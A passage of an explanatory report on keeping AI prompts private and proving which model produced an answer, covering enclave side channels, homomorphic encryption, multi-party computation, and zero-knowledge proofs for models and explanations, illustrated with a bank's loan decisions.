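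The second attack needs no physical access. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) acted as a cloud operator who controls the machine's main software but can't read the enclave's memory. They recovered users' prompts from traces of which parts of memory the enclave had used. The tokenizer leaks the prompts because it looks up each piece of text in a table, and each piece produces a recognisable pattern of look-ups. The tokenizer runs on the CPU before the model starts, so an enclave on the GPU doesn't prevent the leak.

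The team tested three generations of Intel server processors, and all were vulnerable. They didn't test AMD's enclaves, which work differently, so the result doesn't apply directly to Meta's service. But it probably applies to the OpenPcc prototype, which runs on TDX. Intel's threat model also excludes this kind of side channel. In November 2025, the team notified Intel and companies that rely on enclaves for private AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

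Unlike TEE.fail, this attack has a software fix that providers can apply. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory use looks the same whatever the text is. It handles the full Llama 3.2 vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and they found the extra time acceptable because the model's computation takes much longer. Software inside the enclave can also monitor for the unusual memory activity the attack causes. A lasting solution would require changes to the chips.

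### Whether enclaves are private enough

Privacy advocates doubt that enclaves justify sending private messages to a company's servers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, raised this objection in September 2026 in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) compare enclaves with end-to-end encryption, which gives mathematical guarantees that the company running a messaging service can't read the messages. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the user's device, and question whether enclaves solve the problem for processing on a server. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which accompanies an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, dkg argues more bluntly that confidential computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. Running AI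 locally is the better first option for private chats.

TEE.fail and TDXRay support this objection for messaging, where end-to-end encryption already keeps the company out and a server-side enclave would give it a new way in. The bank has less protection to begin with, because its provider can currently read every payslip routinely. With an enclave, the provider would have to tamper with hardware, exploit a side channel or hide something in the published code. Each of these is harder than opening a log file and riskier if someone finds out.

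If the bank uses an enclave service, it should write its own attestation checks and ask whether the tokenizer resists attacks like TDXRay. It should also prefer a provider that rents its machines from a separate cloud company, because the provider would then need that company's help to attack the hardware. Alternatively, the bank could follow dkg's advice and run an open model such as gpt-oss-120b on its own computers. The payslips would never leave the bank, but the bank would have to buy the hardware and secure it against its own staff.

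## Computing on prompts that stay encrypted

An enclave still decrypts the payslips, so the customer's privacy depends on the chip that protects them. Two cryptographic methods avoid decrypting them on the provider's machines. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the bank sends ciphertext, the provider computes on it without the key, and the bank decrypts the result. With secure multi-party computation (MPC), the bank splits its data among several computers, none of which can read it alone. Researchers have run language models both ways, though the models are small by current standards and the runs are very slow.

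### Adding numbers without seeing them

A toy scheme, which anyone could break, shows how FHE works. All its arithmetic is modulo 1000, which means keeping only the last three digits. The bank's secret key is 7. To encrypt a digit $m$, the bank picks a random number $a$ and a small random error $e$, and sends the pair

$$(a,\;\; 7a+100m+e)$$

With $a=12$ and $e=1$, the digit 2 becomes (12, 285), because 84 + 200 + 1 = 285. With $a=30$ and $e=-2$, the digit 3 becomes (30, 508). The provider can add the two pairs part by part without knowing the 7, which gives (42, 793). The bank then computes 793 − 7 × 42 = 499 and rounds it to the nearest hundred, 500, so the sum is 5.

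The provider can also multiply an encrypted number by a number it knows, such as a model weight. Multiplying (12, 285) by 3 gives (36, 855), which the bank decrypts by computing 855 − 252 = 603 and reading the result as 6.

Without the errors, anyone who knew what a few ciphertexts contained could solve for the key with school algebra. The errors make the equations only approximately true, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve such equations when the key consists of tens of thousands of numbers. The toy scheme is insecure because an attacker can try all 1,000 possible keys.

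But the errors grow as the provider computes. Tripling the first ciphertext raised its error from 1 to 3. Decryption works only while the total error is smaller than 50. If the provider adds 30 encryptions of 0, each with an error of 2, the total error reaches 60 and the bank decrypts the sum as 1 instead of 0.

### Multiplication and bootstrapping

Multiplying two encrypted numbers is harder. Underneath the key, the ciphertexts for 2 and 3 contain 201 and 298. Their product is 59,898, which is far too large for a modulus of 1000. Real schemes therefore start with a much larger modulus. In the scheme that most encrypted language models use, the provider divides the ciphertext and the modulus after each multiplication, by 100 in the toy's case. The 59,898 becomes about 599, which the bank reads as 6. A modulus of ten million would shrink to 100,000 and then to 1,000, so it would allow two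 multiplications in a row. Cryptographers call each of these steps a level. (The product of two pairs also involves the square of the key. The bank supplies a special evaluation key that lets the provider turn the result back into an ordinary pair.)

A transformer needs many more multiplications in a row than any practical modulus allows. Bootstrapping solves this problem. The technique goes back to Craig Gentry, whom DESILO (2026), a Korean encryption company, credits with inventing FHE in 2009. The bank gives the provider an encrypted copy of the secret key. When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the provider runs the decryption steps, such as 793 − 7 × 42 and the rounding, using the encrypted 7 instead of the real one. These steps all run under encryption, so the output is a fresh ciphertext of 5, and the provider never sees the 5.

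Bootstrapping allows a computation of any length, but it is slow, so engineers try to do it as rarely as possible and at the points where it takes the least time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) roughly halved the bootstrapping time for Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, just by choosing those points better.

### A transformer layer under encryption

The usual scheme for language models is CKKS, named after the initials of its four inventors. It is designed for approximate numbers and treats the small errors as rounding, so its results are slightly inexact, like those of ordinary decimal arithmetic on a computer. Bootstrapping in CKKS restores the levels but adds a small error.

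*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Themis, a CKKS system that its developers describe as the first open-source version of a complete encrypted Llama-3. If the bank used Themis, its own computer would tokenize the customer's file, look up the vector for each token and encrypt the vectors. The provider would hold the model's weights unencrypted and compute on the encrypted activations.

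The first task is packing, which means deciding where in the ciphertexts each number goes. A ciphertext in Themis has 32,768 slots, and an activation of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so eight activations fit at one number per slot. The provider can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, or rotate all the slots by the same number of places. It can't pick out one number and move it, so it has to build the whole layer from these three operations. Poor packing adds many extra rotations.

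Multiplying a matrix of weights $A$ by an encrypted vector $x$ with $D$ entries is possible with just these operations:

$$Ax=\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}D_k(A)\odot\rho^k(x)$$

Here $\rho^k$ rotates the vector by $k$ places, $\odot$ multiplies slot by slot, and $D_k(A)$ lists the entries on the $k$-th diagonal of the matrix, wrapping around at the edge. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has diagonals (1, 4) and (2, 3). To multiply this matrix by the vector (5, 6), we multiply the first diagonal by (5, 6) to get (5, 24), and the second by the rotated vector (6, 5) to get (12, 15). The sum is (17, 39), the same as in ordinary matrix multiplication.

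This covers the steps that produce queries, keys and values, and most of the feed-forward part. In attention, the queries and keys are both encrypted, so comparing them means multiplying one ciphertext by another.

CKKS cannot directly compute exponentials, divisions or square roots, which occur in softmax (the formula that turns attention scores into weights) and in normalisation (which rescales each activation to a standard size). The provider approximates them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. A simple approximation of $e^x$ is $1+x+x^2/2$. It gives 0.905 at $x=-0.1$, which is correct to three decimals, but 8.5 at $x=-5$, where the true value is 0.007. A polynomial that stays accurate over a wider range has a higher degree and uses up more levels.

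It therefore pays to keep the numbers in a narrow range. For softmax, Themis uses an identity that relates the weights for a set of scores to the weights for scores twice as large:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(2x)_i=\frac{\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}(x)_j^2}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%. Squaring these weights and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 88% and 12%, which are the weights for scores of 4 and 2. The provider can therefore shrink the scores until a simple polynomial approximates the exponential well, then square and rescale the weights until they match the original scores. Each repetition doubles the scores that the weights represent. Most layers of Llama-3-8B needed two doublings, and the last layer needed five.

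Fan and colleagues measured the range of values at each point in the model on sample text, then widened each range by a factor of 1.2. They found similar ranges for two general collections, Wikipedia articles and web pages, but point out that this doesn't guarantee that every input will stay within them. A year of bank transactions looks quite different from an encyclopedia article. If a value fell outside its range, the polynomial's result could be wildly wrong, and the provider couldn't notice because it can't read the value. The bank would want these ranges tested on loan files before relying on the recommendation.

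### Six minutes for 128 tokens

On one Nvidia H100 GPU, Themis took 366.4 seconds to pass 128 tokens through all 32 layers of the model. A system that Fan and colleagues built in the style of THOR, an earlier design, took 1,651.9 seconds with the same model and hardware. Most of the difference came from encoding the weights, which the provider must put in the same slot format as a ciphertext before multiplying the two. The THOR-style layout needed 425,984 encoded weights per layer and could rarely reuse one. Themis arranges the data so that one encoded weight works for several ciphertexts, which cut encoding time in the first layer from about 30 seconds to one.

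The comparison probably overstates Themis's advantage, because the researchers adapted the baseline themselves from a design for BERT-base, a much smaller model. THOR's own published time was 602 seconds for 128 tokens of BERT-base on an older GPU.

The encrypted model's accuracy remains unclear. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Swapping in the polynomials without encryption raised perplexity only from 12.67 to 12.79 on eight short samples. The paper has "XXX" where the perplexity for the encrypted run should be. The remaining evidence is one test prompt, on which three encrypted runs all gave the expected next token.

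Themis takes 366 seconds to make one pass over a short paragraph, which produces a single new token. The average request in the hosting data from the first section had about 5,850 tokens. If the time grew only in proportion to length, Themis would need 4.7 hours to process such a request. It would probably need longer, because attention compares tokens in pairs, and a request 46 times as long has about 2,100 times as many pairs.

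Writing the letter takes additional time. Yu and colleagues' system, Cachemir, speeds up the writing by keeping an encrypted KV cache, so that each new token requires work on only one new activation. They report less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU. At 100 seconds per token, a 412-token letter would take over 11 hours.

Encrypting only the secret part of a prompt can save time. Fan and colleagues cite a system that processed 4,096 tokens with Llama-2-7B in 85 seconds on eight consumer GPUs, but only the last 128 tokens were secret. The bank could leave its standing instructions and perhaps its lending policy unencrypted, but the account history has to stay secret and could easily run to thousands of tokens.

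### Splitting the prompt between computers

MPC avoids most of this arithmetic by using more than one computer. Suppose the customer's monthly income is €2,100 and all arithmetic is modulo 10,000. The bank picks a random number, say 7,345, and sends it to one computer, then sends 4,755 to another. The two numbers add up to 12,100, which is 2,100 modulo 10,000, but each on its own is a random number. They are called shares, and the technique is called secret sharing. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds the shares it holds, without contacting the other.

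Multiplication does require contact. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, use the standard method, in which the computers start with shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c$. To multiply the secrets $x$ and $y$, they reveal to each other only the differences $\alpha=x-a$ and $\beta=y-b$, and then use

$$xy=c+\alpha b+\beta a+\alpha\beta$$

With $x=6$, $y=4$, $a=2$, $b=3$ and $c=6$, the differences are 4 and 1, and the formula gives 6 + 12 + 2 + 4 = 24. Each computer gets a share of 24. Neither computer knows $a$ or $b$, so neither can learn anything about $x$ or $y$ from the differences. The computers need a new set of random numbers for each multiplication.

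A language model performs billions of multiplications per token, and functions such as softmax each take several rounds of messages between computers. The computers can send many of these messages together, but the volume of data is still large. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) lists published time and traffic figures for several systems. One of them, PUMA, uses three computers on a fast local network and needs 164 seconds and 2.1 gigabytes of traffic for each token from a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 412-token letter would take 19 hours and 865 gigabytes of traffic.

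The bank also has to assume that the computers' operators don't collude. Anyone who holds both 7,345 and 4,755 can add them up, and the bank would never find out. If one provider rents out all three machines, the shares don't hide anything from that provider. The assumption would be more convincing if the operators were companies with separate owners in separate countries, but their machines would have to communicate over long distances, which slows down every round.

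The bank can avoid the assumption by acting as one of the two parties itself. It then keeps one share of everything and has no reason to help the provider read the customer's file. However, the bank's computers have to take part throughout the computation, whereas with FHE they can send the ciphertext and wait.

Many systems combine the two techniques, using FHE for the large matrix products and MPC for softmax and similar functions. FESC does this with the client as one of the parties. It also replaces the transformer with a state-space model, which reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. A 12-layer model of this type processed 2,048 encrypted tokens in 77 minutes on one GPU, or in 36 minutes on four. Of these systems, FESC comes closest to handling a text as long as a loan file with every token encrypted.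 But the model is far smaller than a commercial one, and a provider that uses a transformer would need a different model to adopt this approach.

### A chatbot the public could try

On 30 November 2026, the Belgian company Belfort Labs opened an FHE chatbot, Bel-0, to the public for three days. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B and produces 1.7 tokens a second on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, so the bank's letter would take about four minutes to write. According to WIRED figures reported by the French technology site Clubic, Bel-0 produces about two words a second, compared with 140 for an ordinary chatbot, and costs over 600 times as much as a standard model. A letter that normally costs one cent to generate would cost more than €6, which a bank might pay for a €12,000 loan.

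The preview offered no privacy from Belfort. Creating a set of keys takes about an hour, so the company gave all visitors the same key and stored it on its own server, where it could have decrypted every conversation. Belfort told visitors not to enter real sensitive data. A bank could probably avoid this particular problem by creating its own keys once and using them for every application after that.

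The model's limited ability is a bigger obstacle. Volný's *Vznikla AI, která dokáže odpovídat na otázky, aniž by je přečetla* (2026) reports that Bel-0 handles each question separately and can't follow up on an earlier one. When WIRED's reporter asked where to have lunch in a particular part of Brooklyn, Bel-0 suggested restaurants all over New York. Some of this is expected of a model with 8 billion weights, even without encryption.

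Belfort calls Bel-0 "the first LLM that runs entirely on encrypted data", a claim that is hard to reconcile with earlier work. In 2025, *EncryptedLLM* reported an encrypted pass through GPT-2 on a GPU, more than 200 times faster than on an ordinary processor. In September of that year, the chip company Cornami (2025) and DESILO claimed to have deployed an FHE-based language model with "real-world speed and accuracy". Cachemir generated encrypted tokens with an 8-billion-weight model in February 2026, and Themis followed in September. Bel-0 may still be the first such chatbot that anyone could try in a browser. If its speed figure is right, it is also much faster than Cachemir, which took 100 seconds per token, though Bel-0 ran on much more powerful hardware.

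According to Takvim's *Yapay zekaya yazdıklarınız artık size kalıyor!*, the cryptographer Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University considers Bel-0 a major technical achievement but far from ready for practical use. Belfort wants to adapt the model to encryption and then design its own chips. It hopes to offer a cloud service by 2029 that is more efficient than running a model locally.

### One comparable pair in 1,891

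The published results give little basis for ranking these systems. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems from 2022 to 2026 and asked whether a reader could fairly compare the main results of each of the 1,891 pairs. They checked eight conditions, including whether both systems protect the same things against the same attacker, whether they run the same kind of model, and whether their results include the same overheads. Only one pair met all eight, because one team had rebuilt the other's system. Even those two teams disagree about whether to count the client's preparation time.

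The figure of 1,891 makes the field look slightly worse than it is, because it includes pairs that nobody would want to compare, such as a text classifier and a chatbot. Only 395 pairs ran the same kind of workload. One out of 395 is still very low, and the most common obstacle was a difference in the attacker or in the number of parties. A three-computer system that is secure only if its operators don't collude may well be faster than a two-party system without that requirement, but its security guarantee is weaker. Das and colleagues also found that better cryptography contributed to the reported gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but always alongside another change, such as different hardware, model accuracy or ways of counting time.

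The largest model run under conventional protection grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, and the record has not changed since. Two systems ran larger models, but one model uses only about 2.8 billion of its 16.4 billion weights for any one token, and the other system encrypted only part of the computation for its 70-billion-weight model. Das and colleagues stopped collecting papers in July 2026, but Themis and Bel-0 would not have changed the record, since both use models with 8 billion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more than 120 times the size of the 13-billion-weight model.

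To estimate what a larger model would cost, they fitted curves to the results within each paper and extended them to 70 billion weights. The table gives their figures for one generated token:

| System | Protection | Published time, 7–13 billion weights | Projected time, 70 billion | Projected traffic, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | MPC with two parties and a trusted dealer of random keys | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of keys |
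| PUMA | MPC with three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 21 GB |
| BumbleBee | FHE and MPC combined, two parties | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 18 GB |
| NEXUS, 32 requests at once | FHE | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | Not given |
| NEXUS, one request | FHE | 28 minutes | 4 hours | Not given |

An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token. SIGMA looks fastest partly because its time excludes key delivery, which would take about 20 minutes on a fast local network. The two NEXUS rows matter for a bank because the bank receives many applications and could process them in batches.

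These projections are rough because some systems had published results for only one model size, so Das and colleagues had to assume how running time grows with size. Other assumptions gave results of the same order of magnitude. A bigger uncertainty is how quickly the published measurements become outdated. NEXUS needed 28 minutes to produce a token, while Bel-0 reportedly needs 0.6 seconds with a model of similar size and better hardware. If Bel-0's time grew with model size as NEXUS's does in the table, a 70-billion-weight version would need about five seconds per token, and the letter would take around 35 minutes. Nobody has shown that Bel-0 would scale this way, but the four hours in the last row shouldn't be taken as a limit on FHE.

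### What the provider can still learn

Even if the content is perfectly encrypted, the provider still knows how much of it there is. Fan and colleagues treat prompt length and running time as public. Zhu and colleagues include sequence lengths, message sizes and timing in their list of what their system reveals.

In other respects, the provider learns less from timing than it would on an ordinary service. It can't see the encrypted values, so it has to perform the same operations whatever those values are. The tokenizer runs at the bank, which removes the leak that TDXRay exploited in enclaves.

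The length of the answer is harder to hide. The provider can't see the end token, so the bank would have to tell it when to stop, and the letter's length could again reveal the outcome. The bank could instead always request 600 tokens and discard the surplus. At Cachemir's 100 seconds per token, generating the surplus after a 412-token letter would take another five hours.

All of these guarantees also assume a provider that may study everything it receives but follows the protocol exactly, as in the threat model for Themis. Fan and colleagues exclude malicious servers and side channels. They also treat the weights as public and don't try to protect them, which is reasonable for Llama. A provider with a secret model could use a system such as Cachemir or FESC, which are designed to hide the weights from the client as well.

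A dishonest provider could run a smaller model than the one it promised, and the result would still decrypt normally. It would have more reason to do this than on an ordinary service, because encryption multiplies the computation needed for each extra weight. Encryption also helps the bank test for this, since a provider that can't read the prompts can't recognise test questions by their content and use the promised model only for those. But tests give only statistical evidence about the service as a whole. To show that the promised model produced a particular customer's recommendation, the provider would have to supply a proof of the computation along with the ciphertext.

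## Proving which model ran and which explanation is genuine

The bank pays for one model but can't see which one answers. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider can save money without changing the model's name by running a smaller model, storing the weights with less precision, skipping layers, cutting off part of the input, allowing less reasoning or returning a cached answer to a similar request. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) warn in *ExpProof* that explanations can also mislead, because a company with a secret model can decide with one model and explain with another, or adjust the explanation method until a discriminatory decision looks harmless. Their example is a bank that refuses a loan and wants to give a reason the applicant can't contest.

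A zero-knowledge proof can rule out some of this cheating. The provider proves that a particular computation produced the answer without revealing anything else, so the weights stay secret. Unlike attestation, the proof doesn't require trusting a chip.

### Commit, convert, prove, check

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. Many systems use a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing each piece of the data, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. The provider can later show that a piece belongs to the committed data by revealing it with one neighbouring hash per level of the tree, or 20 hashes for a million pieces. Anyone can test guesses against a plain hash, so a commitment that must hide its contents also mixes in random numbers.

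A commitment doesn't show that the weights are good or that they belong to the advertised model. The bank has to test the model under that commitment and then require the same commitment for every loan. Auditors also need to know that the model running is the one that was tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants paid considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, because earlier test results may not apply to a modified model.

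Next, the provider turns the model into arithmetic over a finite field, usually the whole numbers modulo a prime. It rounds the weights and activations to whole numbers. For functions such as exponentials, it proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a table of permitted pairs. The numbers must not wrap around. Modulo 101, for example, 103 is the same as 2, so a dishonest provider could swap one for the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) works modulo 2,130,706,433 and sets limits at each step that keep every value below that number.

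The provider then computes the answer and the proof. Checking can take far less work than recomputing, as a test by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds shows. Suppose the provider has multiplied two matrices:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

To check $C$, the bank picks the vector $r=(1,1)$. It computes $Br=(11,15)$ and then $A(Br)=(41,93)$. It also computes $Cr$, which is $(41,93)$. If the provider had changed the last entry of $C$ from 50 to 51, $Cr$ would be $(41,94)$ and the bank would notice.

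For matrices with 2,880 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 24 billion multiplications, while the check takes 25 million. But a provider that knew $r$ in advance could change the bottom row to (42, 51), which also gives 93. Real protocols therefore draw $r$ at random after the provider has fixed $C$. If each entry of $r$ can take two billion values, a wrong $C$ has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. This toy check also keeps none of the matrices secret, because the bank needs to see all three.

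Proof systems for large models often use a related method called sumcheck, which doesn't require the bank to see the numbers. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 1, 4, 3 and 7 and claims that they add up to 15. The formula $g(x,y)=1+2x+3y+xy$ gives these four numbers when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1.

1. The provider adds up the two values of $y$ and sends $s_1(x)=g(x,0)+g(x,1)=5+5x$. The bank checks that $s_1(0)+s_1(1)=5+10=15$. It then picks a random $x$, say 4, which gives 25.
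2. The provider sends $s_2(y)=g(4,y)=9+7y$. The bank checks that $9+16=25$ and picks a random $y$, say 10, which gives 79.
3. The provider uses its commitment to prove that $g(4,10)$ is indeed 79.

To claim a total of 16, the provider would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random $x$. The provider must then defend that value in the next step, and the last step exposes the false claim. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

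The bank doesn't have to be online for this, because the provider can derive the random choices by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can't pick convenient ones. The example still reveals a little about the hidden numbers, such as the 79. A zero-knowledge system masks these values with random numbers, but Sable doesn't yet. Solberg estimates that Sable's proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, and recommends Sable for open models.

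### How long a proof takes

In 2024, zkLLM became the first widely cited system to prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights, taking over 13 minutes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the published figures for zkLLM and several successors. The newest systems are Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, both from November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports FlashProve's results on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them per token.

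| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | Not given for this model |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | 21.8 s per run, on a CPU | Not given | Not given |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | 0.7–0.9 s per token, on a CPU | Not given | 1–3.7 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.02 s per token | 4.4–7.9 MiB | Not given |
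| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 s on 24 threads |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 398 s for 16,384 tokens | 346 MiB | 40 s |

The hardware and the statements proved differ between these rows, so they are not a ranking. Attestable's figures come from its own blog, and it hasn't published its code. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, but part of that speedup comes from a newer GPU, and zkLLM hides the weights. Results also vary widely within a single year. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports nearly nine minutes to prove just 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large on a CPU.

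Proving an answer still takes much more computation than producing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as its own engine takes to produce them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary prompt processing. One reason is that the prover has to account for every intermediate value. For 4,096 tokens, Sable commits to about 83 billion of these values, more than twice the number of weights in the model.

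At Sable's speed, proving a loan request with 5,850 input tokens and 412 output tokens would take about two and a half minutes and cost about ten US cents, so money is hardly an obstacle. But neither FlashProve nor Sable fits the bank's case. FlashProve hides the weights of a closed model but handles only 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a loan file contains, while Sable can handle the whole file but isn't safe for closed weights.

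The bank also has to check what each proof covers. Solberg notes that FlashProve by default checks a single token of the reply, doesn't check random sampling, and accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. FlashProve can also check every token, but against a looser rule. Sable covers every generated token, the point where the reply ends, and random draws from a seed that the provider can't choose.

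### The model that was proved and the model that runs

Ordinary services compute with floating-point numbers, which are rounded after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. With two significant digits, 100 + 4 + 4 gives 100 when the 4s are added one at a time, because 104 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 108, which rounds to 110. A provider's software may change the order depending on how busy the machine is. Most proof systems avoid this problem by proving the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers.

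The whole-number version can give different answers. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary floating-point replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. An honest provider therefore can't simply add strict proofs to the replies it already sends, and would have to serve the whole-number version instead. The mismatches don't suggest that anyone swapped the model. Sable includes software for serving a whole-number version, but its version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, general-knowledge and mathematics scores stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. The bank would need to test the whole-number version on loan files before using it.

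Song tries to keep the ordinary software. The provider records its actual computation, and the proof checks random pieces of it, allowing for normal rounding. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, $k$ random checks find at least one fault with probability

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k$$

Ten checks catch a fault 99.9% of the time if half of the work is faulty, but only 40% of the time if 5% of it is. At Song's default settings, the proof can still pass if just under half of the computation or of the generated tokens break the rules. This is reasonable protection against a provider that runs a cheaper model, since nearly all of its computation would be wrong, but it doesn't protect against someone who changes the single word "approve" to "refuse". The design is recent work by one researcher, who hasn't finished the proof that the fastest version hides the weights.

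### Cheaper checks

The bank can check for a substituted model by sending test prompts and comparing the answers with the approved model's recorded answers. Suppose the approved model recommends refusal for one test file 73% of the time, and a cheaper model does so 60% of the time. With 200 answers, the difference is about four standard errors, so the bank would almost certainly notice. But if the provider used the cheaper model for only a tenth of requests, the rate would fall by 1.3 percentage points, and the bank would need 20,000 answers for equally strong evidence. A provider that could read the test file might also send it to the approved model every time. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds checks on top of encrypted or secret-shared computation.

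A trusted party with the model's weights can check which model ran by rerunning the request. In TOPLOC, the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, and the checker recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. Song notes that such methods need the weights, the full prompt and sometimes the random seed, which a customer of a closed service doesn't have. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement might have access to them.

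Another option is to commit to all the activations and reveal only a random sample. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares this with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The evidence was larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and it reveals some of the weights to the checker. Because it covers only a sample, it gives weaker assurance than a full proof.

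Signed logs are simpler still. The provider records each request, the answer and the name of the model, and signs the entry. To make the log tamper-evident, it includes the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,\text{entry}_i)$$

If the bank or a regulator keeps a copy of the latest hash, the provider can't change an old entry without changing every later hash. But the provider, the party the bank wants to check, can still sign a false entry.

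A log becomes more useful when the provider may have to prove any entry in it. Each entry would need to contain the commitment to the weights and everything required to repeat the computation. A regulator could then pick 50 letters at random and demand a proof for each. If the provider had used the wrong model for one letter in ten, the regulator would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. Proving only a sample takes far less computation than proving every letter, but it leaves most customers without a proof for their own.

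Signed records can also show where generated media came from. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed, a program can attach a signed record to an image or video, naming the tool that made it and listing later edits. If the bank published a generated advertisement, viewers could use the record to check where it came from. The record is easy to lose, for instance when someone takes a screenshot, so an image without one may still be generated. The record also doesn't explain why the model produced that particular image.

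### Proving that an explanation was computed correctly

ExpProof applies the same tools to explanations. The company commits to the model's weights before any customer sends a request, and can also commit to the explanation method's settings. The model's design, such as the number of layers, is public. For each customer, the company returns a decision, an explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.

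The explanations come from LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on many altered versions of the input. Yadav and colleagues changed how it runs so that a proof would be practical:

- **Choosing the altered inputs.** A dishonest company could pick inputs that make its model look fair. In ExpProof, the company commits to one random number and the customer supplies another. A hash function turns their sum into the altered inputs, so neither side controls them.
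- **Weighting them.** LIME's weights come from an exponential function, and the proof looks up its values in a table. A simpler version leaves the weighting out.
- **Fitting the formula.** Repeating the whole search for the best formula inside the proof would be slow. The company instead supplies its formula with a lower bound on the error that any formula could achieve. If the error is 10.02 and the bound is 10.00, the formula is within 0.02 of the best possible.

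The tests used three standard datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 facts per person. The models were random forests of five or six decision trees, and neural networks with two layers of 16 units. With 300 altered inputs per explanation, a proof for a neural network took up to 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kB. The versions of LIME predicted the model's behavior near the original input about equally well. A variant that first looks for the nearest input with the opposite decision took nearly five minutes.

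Yadav and colleagues didn't try language models, which are far larger than their networks of fewer than 700 weights. Each of their explanations requires a proof of 300 runs of the model. If each run took as long to prove as 4,096 tokens do in Sable, one explanation would take 7.7 hours on one GPU and cost about $19. ContextCite, which needed 32 runs in one example, would cut this to 49 minutes and $2. These estimates leave out the proof of the fitting step. Someone would also have to set rules for altering text, since deleting a sentence is less clear-cut than changing an income by a small amount. If a provider used Sable for a closed model and proved each run separately, 67 explanations of 300 runs each would bring it to the 20,000 proofs at which the weights leak.

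### Correct is not the same as faithful

An ExpProof certificate shows that the company ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's answer is faithful. In the earlier loan example, LIME's formula gave 0.84 for the full file instead of 0.90, and the certificate would still be valid despite that error.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest company could also train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent explanations. The company could commit to that model, run LIME on it correctly, and pass every check. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of how the company trained the model. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves each fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights in 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes. Proving a thousand steps would take about 1.4 to 2.9 days. Someone would still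 have to examine the training data and the goal of the training, because a proof can be valid even if the training procedure was biased.

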